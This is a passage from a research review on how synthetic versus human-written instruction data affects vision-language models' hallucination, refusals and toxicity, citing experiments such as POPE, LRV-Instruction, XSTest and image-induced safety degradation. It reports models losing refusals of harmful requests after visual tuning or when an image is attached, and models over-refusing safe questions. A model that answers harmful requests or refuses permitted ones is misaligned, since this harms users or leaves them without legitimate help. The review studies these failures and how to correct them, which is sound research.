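An unchanging second model seemed to slow the decline, and two models that retrained on each other's output did worst. Some of these differences are uncertain. The scores of 0.017 ± 0.012 and 0.032 ± 0.018 overlap, so the redrawn images may not have helped. BLEU-4 also penalises accurate captions phrased differently from COCO's, and BLIP-2's captions were much longer than COCO's from the start. The model and dataset are small by current standards, and a large VLM might decline more slowly or differently.

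Developers of large VLMs rarely train under such conditions. Clark and colleagues trained a captioning model on people's descriptions of videos, then used its captions to produce a million question-answer pairs for Molmo2. This was a single round that started from human data, and the final training mixture also contained many human labels. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the first few rounds even improved how well the captions matched the photos, with the match peaking in the third round by one measure and in the fifth by another.

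## Does synthetic instruction data make models describe things that are not there?

Synthetic instruction data can make models describe things that are not there, but the content of the examples seems to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote them. LLaVA-Instruct, which GPT-4 wrote without access to the photos, pushed models towards saying yes to questions about absent objects. Another dataset written by a text-only GPT-4 had the opposite effect; it included many questions whose correct answer is no. Long human-written descriptions can also lead a small VLM to invent details.

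Researchers have suggested four main causes: a teacher model that never saw the image, answers more detailed than the image supports, objects that often occur together, and questions whose answer is nearly always yes. They have tested the last cause directly, by changing only the balance of yes and no answers, and the amount of detail almost as directly. The comparisons that tested the teacher's access to the image also changed other things, and the evidence on objects that occur together is mostly correlational.

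### A teacher that never saw the image

When Li and colleagues designed POPE in 2023, they noticed that InstructBLIP, trained mainly on short answers from public datasets, described far fewer nonexistent objects than VLMs trained mostly on text from language models. They suspected that the language models had added plausible details that were not in the images. *HalluciDoctor* (2023), which proposes a way to clean such data, traces one error, a nonexistent pedestrian crossing a street, to LLaVA's data.

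Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, disagree about where the errors come from. They inspected data written by GPT-4 and concluded that GPT-4 had not added any objects. They attributed the errors to the COCO objects it had received as input, some of which were so small, blurred or hidden that even people struggled to find them. They don't report how many examples they inspected, and their conclusion covers only whether objects exist. GPT-4 did make mistakes about position, such as putting a car on the wrong side of the SUV in the garage photo.

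If models hallucinate mainly because the teacher that wrote their training data couldn't see the images, a teacher that can see them should produce a model that hallucinates less. In *To See is to Believe*, however, LLaVA-1.5's POPE scores fell slightly when conversations written by GPT-4V, which could see the images, replaced LLaVA-Instruct. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because most of the training data stayed the same, which may have kept the scores high with either set, and POPE doesn't test colours or positions.

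### Answers longer than the image supports

A long answer contains more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. When asked for a brief description, InstructBLIP wrote 7.5 words on average, and 3.4% of its captions mentioned an absent object. LLaVA averaged 91 words, and 62.7% of its captions mentioned one. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because MiniGPT-4 averaged 116 words, but only 31.5% of its captions mentioned an absent object.

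To make the comparison fairer, Zhai and colleagues had each model describe 100 photos, writing about 100 words and naming about nine objects for each. GPT-4 then checked the objects against human labels. An object that wasn't in the photo appeared in 72% of InstructBLIP's captions, the same share as LLaVA's. Training on short answers had apparently hidden InstructBLIP's tendency to invent objects without removing it. But InstructBLIP's training data included LLaVA's examples, so it wasn't trained purely on human-labelled data.

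They also trained LLaVA on three amounts of GPT-4's data. The largest set came from SVIT:

| Training examples | POPE accuracy, random objects | "Yes" answers | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects | Objects per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 73.1% | 72.8% | 72% | 19.7% | 9.2 |
| 158,000 | 75.8% | 69.0% | 82% | 25.3% | 9.3 |
| 2.4 million | 52.3% | 97.0% | 87% | 23.3% | 18.1 |

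Zhai and colleagues conclude that more data of uncertain quality can increase hallucination, but their results are mixed. Going from 80,000 to 158,000 examples improved POPE results but raised the number of captions with invented objects from 72 to 82 out of 100, a difference that could be chance. The model trained on SVIT named twice as many objects per caption, and a slightly smaller share of them were invented. On POPE, however, it answered yes to almost every question and did little better than chance.

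Their explanation is that the image encoder can't pick out some of the objects in the training captions. The model still has to predict the words for these objects, so it learns to guess them from the surrounding words, and later does the same with new images. They support this with a test in which raising the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels per side cut the share of captions with an invented object from 74% to 64%. But a sharper image also helps a model while it is writing a caption, whatever text it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that the training text was at fault.

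### Human and machine descriptions of the same photos

In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) tuned three small VLMs on the long human descriptions in DOCCI and, separately, on Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions of the same photos. They also made a simplified version of each set for each VLM. A language model turned every description into questions, and the VLM answered each question several times. If more than 20% of its answers to a question were wrong, Gemini removed the corresponding detail from the description or made it vaguer.

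One photo shows a monorail passing over three parked limousines near the Sahara hotel in Las Vegas. The VLM counted the limousines correctly in only four of ten attempts, so the description was changed from "three limousines" to "vehicles". It was also changed to say "a hotel" instead of naming the Sahara.

After training, the team split the models' captions into single statements, and three people checked each statement against the image. The table gives the share that a majority judged false:

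| Model | Human descriptions | Gemini's descriptions | Human, simplified | Gemini's, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 20.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% | 18.4% |
| TinyLLaVA | 51.8% | 52.1% | 34.5% | 34.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 33.4% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 15.8% |

Training on human descriptions did not lead any of the three models to make a smaller share of false statements than training on Gemini's, and it led LLaVA-1.5 to make a clearly larger share. People checked about 175 statements per model, from only 20 images, so small differences aren't meaningful. Length probably explains part of LLaVA-1.5's result. The human descriptions averaged 122 words and Gemini's 92, and the model wrote 109 words after training on the human descriptions and 79 after training on Gemini's. But TinyLLaVA also wrote longer captions after training on human text, without making a larger share of false statements.

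Simplifying the human-written descriptions used to train LLaVA-1.5 halved its false statements, but its captions also became less complete. They shrank from 109 words to 55 and included 31.8% of the details in the reference descriptions, down from 48.1%.

It is less certain that the details the model couldn't see caused the contradictions. As a control, Yanuka and colleagues removed details at random. An automatic check that compares captions with reference descriptions put LLaVA-1.5's contradiction rate at 47.2% with the original human text, 34.7% after random removal and 33.7% after removal of the details it couldn't see. More than nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from having less detail of any kind. The team interprets the remaining one-point difference as confirmation that unseen details are harmful, but the difference is small support for that conclusion. Where the text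 is cut does seem to matter somewhat, since deleting whole sentences gave a worse balance between accuracy and coverage.

### Objects that usually appear together

A model may also mention a chair that isn't there because the photo shows a table. Li and colleagues examined the objects that four VLMs invented when captioning COCO photos, which have labels for 80 kinds of object. Depending on the model, 42% to 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most common kinds. In photos with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten kinds that most often appear with one.

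That pattern fits the idea that models learn from their instruction data which objects go together. It would also appear if they had learned this earlier from ordinary text or captions, where chairs and tables also occur together. *HalluciDoctor* comes closer to testing this. It removed false statements from machine-written data, which reduced hallucination, and then added examples of rare object combinations. Leaving out those added examples led to more hallucination.

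The most recent test, from April 2026, separates several kinds of error. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, wrote four questions for each of 3,000 COCO photos. In one example, a baseball scene includes a bat but no cap. Three questions ask whether the photo contains a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. The fourth asks what logo is on the batter's cap, which a model should answer by pointing out that there is no cap. The table gives the share of correct answers:

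| Model | Object is present | Unrelated object is absent | Likely object is absent | Question assumes the likely object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| Molmo 7B | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |

All five models could usually tell whether an object was present when nothing in the scene suggested it. They did worse when the object would have fitted the scene, and worse still when the question assumed it was there. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that misleading questions now cause more hallucination than poor vision does. The models are all fairly small and date from 2025 or earlier, so newer and larger ones may resist such questions better.

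Molmo, whose facts about images came mostly from people, accepted the false assumption in about 70% of cases, more often than either Qwen model. The five models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a comparison of data sources. But it does show that human observations don't prevent this kind of error, perhaps because people describing a photo aloud seldom mention what is missing from it.

### Answers that are nearly always yes

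The bias towards yes is easy to miss in a test score. Suppose a model answers yes for a share $a$ of the objects that are present and a share $b$ of those that are absent. On a test with equal numbers of each,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2a}{1 + a + b}$$

A model that always says yes has $a = b = 1$. On 100 questions, it gets the 50 about present objects right and the 50 about absent objects wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Its recall is 100% because it misses no present object, and its precision is 50% because half of its yes answers are correct. Its F1 is then $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5$, or 67%. If the model learns to reject half of the absent objects without missing any present ones, its accuracy rises by 25 points but its F1 rises by only 13.

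MultiModal-GPT, an early VLM, got exactly these scores on two of POPE's three sets because it answered yes to every question. The early LLaVA that Li and colleagues tested answered yes for 99.8% of the objects that were present and, by the same arithmetic, for about 91% of the randomly chosen absent ones.

Xu and colleagues measured how LLaVA-Instruct affects this bias. Vision-Flan Base, trained only on human labels, scored 85.9 on POPE, and 86.1 after further training on 1,000 examples generated by GPT-4. LLaVA, with only synthetic instruction data, scored 75.3. The share of questions answered "yes" kept rising as they increased the number of synthetic examples from 100 to 158,000.

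It is unclear whether these POPE scores are accuracy or F1, which makes a large difference for LLaVA. An accuracy of 75.3 would be 25 points better than always saying yes, but an F1 of 75.3 would be only 9 points better. The yes rates were also published only as a graph, without exact figures. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the yes rate fell a little between 80,000 and 158,000 examples before rising sharply with SVIT, so the bias depends on something besides the number of synthetic examples.

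The most likely reason is that synthetic data gives a model little practice at rejecting absent objects. GPT-4's input listed only things in the photo, so it was unlikely to generate questions about anything else. Some of Vision-Flan's tasks do give this practice, such as picking out the one listed object that is in the photo or deciding whether an animal is present. Task variety also helps a little. With 100,000 human-labelled examples, the POPE score was 81.0 for ten tasks and 83.3 for 187, and even the ten-task model beat LLaVA. Xu and colleagues also mention long answers and misleading combinations of objects as possible causes of hallucination, but they didn't test these separately.

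### Synthetic examples that teach a model to say no

If the problem is a lack of negative examples, a language model can write them. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, had GPT-4 write a dataset of 400,000 examples called LRV-Instruction. GPT-4 again worked only from text, but it had much more text per image because the photos came from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people had described about 21 regions of each image.

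Some of the instructions are ordinary, and others are deliberately misleading. The misleading ones may mention an object that isn't there, such as a hot air balloon. They may also wrongly describe something that is there, such as a woman's clothes, or change a fact such as a name or date. The answers to these instructions correct the mistake. The prompt limited answers to 30 words because the team thought long synthetic answers tended to include unrelated details.

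The team used the new data to tune two VLMs, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl. mPLUG-Owl is the more informative case, because its original training data included LLaVA-Instruct and the team replaced only that part:

| Test | With LLaVA-Instruct | With LRV-Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| MME, correct answer is yes | 62% | 69% |
| MME, correct answer is no | 55% | 78% |
| POPE, random objects | 52% | 86% |
| POPE, common objects | 57% | 73% |
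| POPE, objects that fit the scene | 60% | 65% |

The figures are all accuracies. The largest gains came on questions where the old model had answered yes too often, but accuracy on the other questions also rose. On POPE's random objects, accuracy rose by 34 points but F1 by only 20, from 68 to 88, as expected from the arithmetic above. MiniGPT-4 improved less, from 54% to 68% on MME's no questions and from 53% to 58% on its yes questions, possibly because the team trained only its connector.

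The last row may understate the gain. mPLUG-Owl, the old model, did best here on the objects that fit the scene, which is odd because those are meant to be the hardest. Li and colleagues measured 50.7% for it on those objects.

GPT-4 wrote both datasets from text alone, so the difference can't be explained by the data being synthetic or by GPT-4 not seeing the images. LRV-Instruction has misleading questions, but it also has shorter answers, richer input and more kinds of task. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran a test that varied only the proportion of positive and negative examples. Trained only on positive examples, the model answered less than 10% of the negative questions correctly. This rose to over half with two positive examples for each negative one, and to over 80% with equal numbers, when the model still answered 92% of the positive questions correctly. Trained only on negative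 examples, the model learned to say no and got only 10% of the positive questions right.

This test of data balance is the clearest test of any of the four causes, but its questions came from the same process as the training data, and the answers were only yes or no. GPT-4 also graded free-form answers for accuracy from 0 to 10, using the region descriptions. The tuned mPLUG-Owl scored 8.9 on questions about absent objects and 6.5 on questions about false properties, compared with 4.2 and 2.5 for the original model. Noticing that a question gets the colour of someone's shirt wrong requires closer attention to the image than noticing that there is no balloon.

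The human descriptions in Visual Genome weren't essential either. Training data built from machine-made descriptions instead raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on GQA, a general test of questions about photos, from 41% to 60%, compared with 64% for the version based on human descriptions. GQA doesn't measure hallucination specifically, so the machine-made descriptions could still have led to more of it.

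### Captions with fewer false details

Developers can also reduce false statements in synthetic text before they train on it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, did this at Tencent for a set of 100 million captions. GPT-4o wrote a first batch, of which human reviewers kept 43,408. The team trained Qwen2-VL-7B on these, then used preference training to favour its more accurate captions. The share of captions without false details rose from 48.3% to 77.9%, as judged by GPT-4o.

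The share of captions with no false details depends partly on how many details each caption gives. CapFusion, an older set of synthetic captions, had no false details in 72.3% of its captions, but it gave only 2.6 details per caption, and 14% of them were false. For the same images, the new method gave 6.9 details per caption, of which 5.4% were false, and 73.9% of its captions had no false details. The two sets therefore have almost the same share of error-free captions, although details in the new set were false less than half as often.

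To see what a VLM learns from such captions, the team pre-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 million captions each and then gave them all the same light instruction tuning. The second column gives the share of the finished model's own captions that had no false detail:

| Captions used for pre-training | Captions without a false detail | Average of 15 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text attached to images on the web | 39.3% | 57.5 |
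| Recap-DataComp-1B, older synthetic captions | 43.6% | 58.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before the extra training | 66.2% | 62.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after the extra training | 71.9% | 63.4 |

After instruction tuning, the model that started from web text, which website owners mostly write for other purposes, did worst. Before tuning, 68.4% of its captions had no false detail, a higher share than with either of the first two synthetic sets. Web captions are short, so the model may have looked accurate mainly because it wrote little before tuning taught it to write more.

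Synthetic captions can be nearly as bad. Only 29.7% of those in Recap-DataComp-1B were free of false details, though they also described a different sample of images. The last two rows show that Zhang and colleagues' extra training raised the share of clean captions by 5.7 points and the test average by 0.7. Using reasonably careful synthetic captions instead of careless ones made a much larger difference. These results concern pre-training, where a model is trained on far more text than in instruction tuning, and the study did not compare the cleaned captions with careful human ones.

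## Does the source of the data change how often a model gives harmful or offensive answers?

Visual instruction tuning tends to weaken a language model's refusals. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) traced this partly to harmful examples in the training data, and noted that language models had written much of that data. Other experiments suggest that refusals weaken whether people or models wrote the examples, even after researchers remove the harmful ones. The source seems to matter more for offensive language, because a model copies the tone of its training answers. In a 2023 experiment that paired the same photos and opening remarks with replies from either people or GPT-3.5, small models trained on people's replies were about four to sixteen times as toxic as models trained on GPT-3.5's.

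### LLaVA-1.5 and the language model inside it

Zong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna, its language model, the same text-only requests from two tests, AdvBench and XSTest. AdvBench has 500 harmful instructions, and XSTest has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that look unsafe, such as how to shoot a photo. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list.

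| Model | AdvBench, harmful requests answered | XSTest, unsafe questions answered | XSTest, safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, cleaned data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.4% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.1% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, cleaned data | 1.7% | 6.5% | 83.2% |

On XSTest, the share of questions the smaller model answered rose by about 17 points for both unsafe and safe questions. Tuning made it more likely to answer any question that sounds dangerous, which is an improvement only when the question is safe, such as one about photography. The phrase list used to detect refusals may exaggerate the change a little, because it counts a refusal in unusual words as an answer.

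To look for a cause, the team ran Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, over LLaVA-1.5's training data. It flagged 247 of the 665,000 instruction-tuning examples (0.04%), including explicit sexual material, insults to religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The classifier probably missed others.

Retraining the 7-billion-parameter model without the flagged examples reversed only about a fifth of the increase in harmful answers on AdvBench and a quarter of the increase on XSTest. The XSTest improvement was eight fewer harmful answers out of 200, and two training runs on identical data might differ by that much. Cleaning the data reversed most of the larger model's increase on XSTest, but that increase was only nine answers.

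The flagged examples had a larger effect when the team trained with LoRA, which saves computation by training small matrices added to the model instead of all its weights. The 7-billion-parameter LoRA model answered 10.6% of AdvBench's requests and 31.0% of XSTest's unsafe questions. Training on the cleaned data lowered these rates to 6.0% and 21.5%. A few hundred bad examples can therefore make a model noticeably more likely to give harmful answers, but even the models trained on cleaned data answered more harmful requests than Vicuna did.

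These results aren't evidence against synthetic data in particular, because every LLaVA model in the comparison trained on roughly the same mixture, which is mostly human labels. The team trained no model on human-written data alone. The mixture also includes conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. The prompts meant to get around safeguards probably came from those chats, because LLaVA-Instruct's conversations are about ordinary photos. If so, people wrote some of the text that Llama Guard flagged.

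### Losing refusals without harmful data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, cleaned the data more thoroughly before training. They used a newer version of Llama Guard to flag unsafe text and an explicit-image detector to flag images, then removed every flagged example from both LLaVA's captions and its instruction data. They then turned Llama 2 Chat, which had already had safety training with human feedback, into a VLM.

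The team used a classifier to remove harmful answers from the training data, but the harmful-answer rate on SorryBench, a set of harmful text requests, still rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The new model is unlikely to have copied these answers from the training data, because the same classifier judged them and had already removed answers of that kind.

Lee and colleagues report that over-refusal fell as well, with Llama 2 Chat refusing 68.0% of XSTest's safe questions before the visual training and 19.6% after it. However, Zong and colleagues found that the same language model *answered* 68.4% of those questions. The two teams may have used different system prompts or lists of refusal phrases, so over-refusal rates are safer to compare within a study than between studies.

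Lee and colleagues conclude that the visual training itself weakens the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They compared the model's layers before and after training and found notable changes in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to safety. This fits their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because visual training changes many things at once. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) found the same weakening in three VLMs built on three different language models, including on plain requests.

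Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data could make safety-trained chat models less likely to refuse harmful requests. This happened with both human-written data (Dolly) and model-written data (LLaVA-Instruct).

A likely reason is that almost every request in such data gets an answer. Training on it makes openings like "The image features" more probable and openings like "I can't help with that" less probable, and some of this shift carries over to harmful requests. Human labels and GPT-4 paragraphs both have this effect, so the share of refusals in the data would matter more than who wrote it. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) supports this for text-only models. Adding safety examples to an instruction set reduced harmful answers, but adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests.

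### The effect of adding an image

A rival explanation puts the blame on the image input. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, used 1,110 malicious requests, each paired with a harmless photo that wasn't needed to answer it. They changed or removed the photo and had another language model, Llama 3.1, judge whether each reply was safe. The table gives the share of unsafe replies:

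| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and photo | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request and photo with random noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request and blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request and a caption instead of the photo | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

A blank image had nearly the same effect as a photo, so the picture's content can't be the main reason. Liu and colleagues suggest that an image moves the model's internal vectors away from the region where its language model learned to refuse. When they plotted these vectors, requests with and without an image formed clearly separate groups.

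They tested the idea by moving the vectors back, without any retraining:

$$h^{*} = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $h_{\text{image}}$ is the vector for the request with its photo, $h_{\text{text}}$ is the vector for the request alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ is the vector for the request with a meaningless image. The difference in brackets estimates the effect of having any image, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that effect to undo. With this correction, the smaller LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe replies to requests with photos fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. Its scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points. The language model evidently still had the ability to refuse, but the image had suppressed it.

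Every row of a column uses the same weights, so training data can't directly explain why the rows differ. But it may explain why the model responds to images as it does. In LLaVA-1.5's mixture, the examples without images include ChatGPT's replies to all sorts of users, and presumably some refusals. The examples with images mostly pair ordinary questions about ordinary photos with answers. A model could learn that a request with an image always gets an answer. That would fit the sharp drop in unsafe replies when developers add the image-based safety examples that Zong and colleagues made. Human labels for photos would teach the same habit, because they contain no refusals either.

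The table also gives weak evidence that changing the synthetic data makes little difference. With photos, ShareGPT4V's rate is close to LLaVA-1.5 7B's, even though ShareGPT4V was trained on GPT-4V's captions. However, the two models share much of their training data.

The comparisons with Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat measure how much tuning weakened text-only refusals, but this experiment doesn't, because its last row comes from the tuned VLMs and not the original Vicuna. Both explanations could therefore be right, with tuning weakening refusals in text and adding an image weakening them much further.

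### Offensive remarks by people

A model can also offend someone who has asked for nothing harmful. It can learn to do this from human-written data if the writers were rude. For the well-known Image-Chat dataset, crowd workers held about 200,000 short conversations about photos. Researchers asked each speaker to take on one of 215 styles, such as "happy", "fearful" or "cruel", and included negative styles to capture the range of human conversation.

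Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue*, trained a chatbot on Image-Chat and four text-only sets of human conversations. They started from a language model of 2.7 billion parameters that had learned from 1.5 billion Reddit comments. Users set the chatbot's style with a word. Asked to be pompous about a photo of a statue, it claimed to have a nicer one in its backyard. The team ran a classifier for offensive language on first remarks about photos:

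| Speaker and style | Remarks flagged as offensive |
|---|---|
| People, all styles | 35.8% |
| Chatbot, cheerful | 3.3% |
| Chatbot, relaxed | 16.9% |
| Chatbot, angry | 79.5% |
| Chatbot, cruel | 98.8% |

The chatbot has the same weights in the last four rows, so training on human text didn't give it a fixed level of offensiveness. Instead, it learned which words go with each style. The classifier may be oversensitive, since it flagged one in six relaxed remarks, which seems like a lot. A simple list of obscene words flagged at most 0.06% of the remarks in any of these rows, so the remarks the classifier flagged rarely contained swearing.

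Because the training data labelled each remark with its style, developers could keep the human text and still avoid most of the rudeness. Shuster and colleagues trained another version of the chatbot in which a general label, either "positive/neutral" or "negative", replaced the exact style for three quarters of the photos. The classifier flagged 16.9% of its opening remarks under the "positive/neutral" label and 67.2% under the "negative" label. When the chatbot replied under the "positive/neutral" label, the classifier flagged 7.0% of its replies to positive or neutral remarks and 13.0% of its replies to negative ones.

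People also write offensive training text without being asked to. *Just Say No* (2021) found that 42% of human replies to toxic Reddit comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. DialoGPT, a text-only chatbot trained on online conversations, had learned this pattern and was twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Image-Chat's toxicity comes from open conversation in assigned moods, so it is a poor guide to how toxic other human-written data is. People producing data for recent VLMs have little reason to insult anyone when they reuse old labels, as for Vision-Flan, or describe pictures aloud, as for PixMo.

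### Human and machine replies to the same photos

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the data's source most directly, in *EXMODD*. They took 9,989 photos from Image-Chat, with the first human remark about each, and had GPT-3.5 write new replies to them. GPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so other models first turned each photo into a paragraph of text. The prompt asked for a reply of at most 16 words, with an explanation, and discouraged generic replies.

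The team then trained three small VLMs on the human replies and, separately, on GPT-3.5's replies to the same remarks and photos. They scored the text with Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, where lower scores mean less toxic text:

| Text scored | Human replies | GPT-3.5's replies |
|---|---|---|
| The training data itself | 5.41 | 0.52 |
| Output of GIT after training | 1.46 | 0.39 |
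| Output of BLIP after training | 1.43 | 0.09 |
| Output of ALBEF after training | 1.69 | 0.11 |

All three models were less toxic after training on the synthetic replies, by a factor of about 4 for GIT and 16 for the other two. GPT-3.5's replies were polite even though the human remarks they answered had a toxicity score of 5.08, almost as high as that of the human replies. Human judges also found GPT-3.5's replies more relevant than the human ones in 56.5% of comparisons, with ties in another 24.7%.

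However, Image-Chat's workers and GPT-3.5 had different instructions. The workers had to reply in an assigned style, sometimes an angry or cruel one, while GPT-3.5's prompt included no style instruction. Much of the difference could come from those instructions. A fairer test would use only the human replies in positive and neutral styles, or assign GPT-3.5 the same styles as the workers.

The three models also differ greatly from current VLMs. They have 177 to 447 million parameters, and none contains a large language model with safety training. Yin and colleagues also tried adding GPT-3.5's replies to the full Image-Chat training set, but measured only the coherence and variety of the results. It therefore remains unclear how much polite text is needed to offset rude text.

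No published experiment appears to have repeated this comparison with a current VLM. None seems to have tuned one copy of a VLM on human-written answers and another on synthetic answers to the same questions, then compared how often each answers harmful requests. Any evidence that either source makes a modern VLM safer is therefore indirect.

### Differences between teachers

Some of that evidence comes from text-only models. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned Meta's original LLaMA, which had no safety training, on 12 instruction datasets, one at a time. They tested the results on ToxiGen, which prompts a model to produce hateful text about various groups of people. The table gives the share of toxic outputs:

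| Instruction data | Source of the answers | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| SuperNI | Older research datasets | 85.3% | 77.3% |
| Flan V2 | Older research datasets | 77.5% | 61.4% |
| CoT | Older datasets, with reasoning by people | 63.0% | 43.9% |
| Dolly | People | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Open Assistant | People | 39.2% | 5.2% |
| Self-Instruct | The original GPT-3 | 89.0% | 89.3% |
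| Unnatural Instructions | A later GPT-3 model | 35.8% | 55.7% |
| Code-Alpaca | A still later GPT-3 model | 84.3% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | The same model as for Code-Alpaca | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 77.2% | 41.2% |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots, with prompts by people | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the human-made datasets left the models highly toxic, and the two lowest toxicity rates at each model size came from training on machine-written answers. But five of the seven synthetic datasets also led to high rates, and at the larger size, Open Assistant's human-written conversations did nearly as well as the best synthetic data. Results for some datasets also differ a lot between the two model sizes, so moderate differences between datasets are unreliable.

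The clearest comparison is between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, which both have 52,002 examples with very similar instructions and differ mainly in which model wrote the answers. Using GPT-4 instead of the GPT-3 model cut toxic outputs from 63.2% to 3.9% for the smaller LLaMA. Replacing most of the human-written sets with most of the synthetic ones would make a smaller difference.

The three datasets with the lowest toxicity rates at 13 billion parameters (GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and Open Assistant) also have the longest answers, averaging 162 to 358 tokens, while no other dataset averages more than 92. Long answers probably don't reduce toxicity by themselves, but they tend to come from data that imitates a helpful assistant talking to a user. Such an assistant sometimes declines a request, which is seldom necessary in datasets of short answers to language exercises.

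Wang and colleagues suspect that the models trained on GPT-4's and ChatGPT's text had learned to refuse too readily. These models gave toxic outputs less often than ChatGPT and GPT-4 themselves, which did so 27.7% and 10.6% of the time. A low toxicity rate on ToxiGen can reflect either good judgement or a habit of refusing anything delicate, and this comparison has no matching measure of over-refusal.

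Human and synthetic data also worked well together. The two LLaMA models had toxicity rates of 51.8% and 76.9% after training on a mixture of four human-made sets. Adding GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and Code-Alpaca to the mixture lowered these rates to 10.6% and 0.1%, even though Code-Alpaca alone had not reduced toxicity.

Vicuna's developers made it by training LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations, so the refusals that Vicuna partly lost when it became LLaVA-1.5 probably came from ChatGPT. Synthetic text can teach a model to refuse harmful requests if it doesn't already. But most current language models already refuse well, and ordinary instruction data, whether synthetic or human-written, is more likely to weaken their refusals.

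### Toxic images

*REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 finished VLMs by asking them to describe bloody images, pornography and photos of protests. It recorded how often each model declined, and scored the descriptions with Perspective, which rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1.

| Model | Declined, bloody | Declined, pornographic | Declined, protest | Toxicity score, pornographic |
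|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT 7B) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.65 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0.40 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 75.6% | 94.9% | 31.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 92.9% | 31.6% | 0.03 |

InstructBLIP, which had trained mostly on short human-labelled answers, never declined in this version, and its other versions declined only some photos of protests. The human labels don't clearly explain this, because LLaVA-1.5, which trained on much more synthetic text, didn't decline any bloody or pornographic images either. BLIP-2, the model InstructBLIP was built on, had no instruction tuning and scored about the same as InstructBLIP, so the labels don't seem to have added toxicity.

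LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of pornography scored lower for toxicity than InstructBLIP's. The cause could be its synthetic data or its longer answers, in which a few explicit words make up less of the text. An accurate description of such an image may also score as toxic without offending the person who asked for it.

Zhang and colleagues count refusals as a sign of safety for all three kinds of image. That is doubtful for protest photos, which a journalist or a blind user might have good reason to want described. By their measure, LLaVA-1.5 was safer with protest photos than with pornography, the reverse of what most developers would want.

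## Can machine-written safety examples make a model harmless again?

A few thousand machine-written safety examples can restore most of a VLM's refusals. In 2024, Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on a safety dataset written by GPT-4V, and the share of harmful image-based requests it answered fell from well over half to about 1%. Later experiments suggest that such data mainly gives the model practice at refusing requests that include an image, which ordinary visual tuning rarely provides. The wording of the refusals hardly affects how many harmful requests the model answers, but it seems to affect how many harmless ones it refuses.

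### The VLGuard dataset

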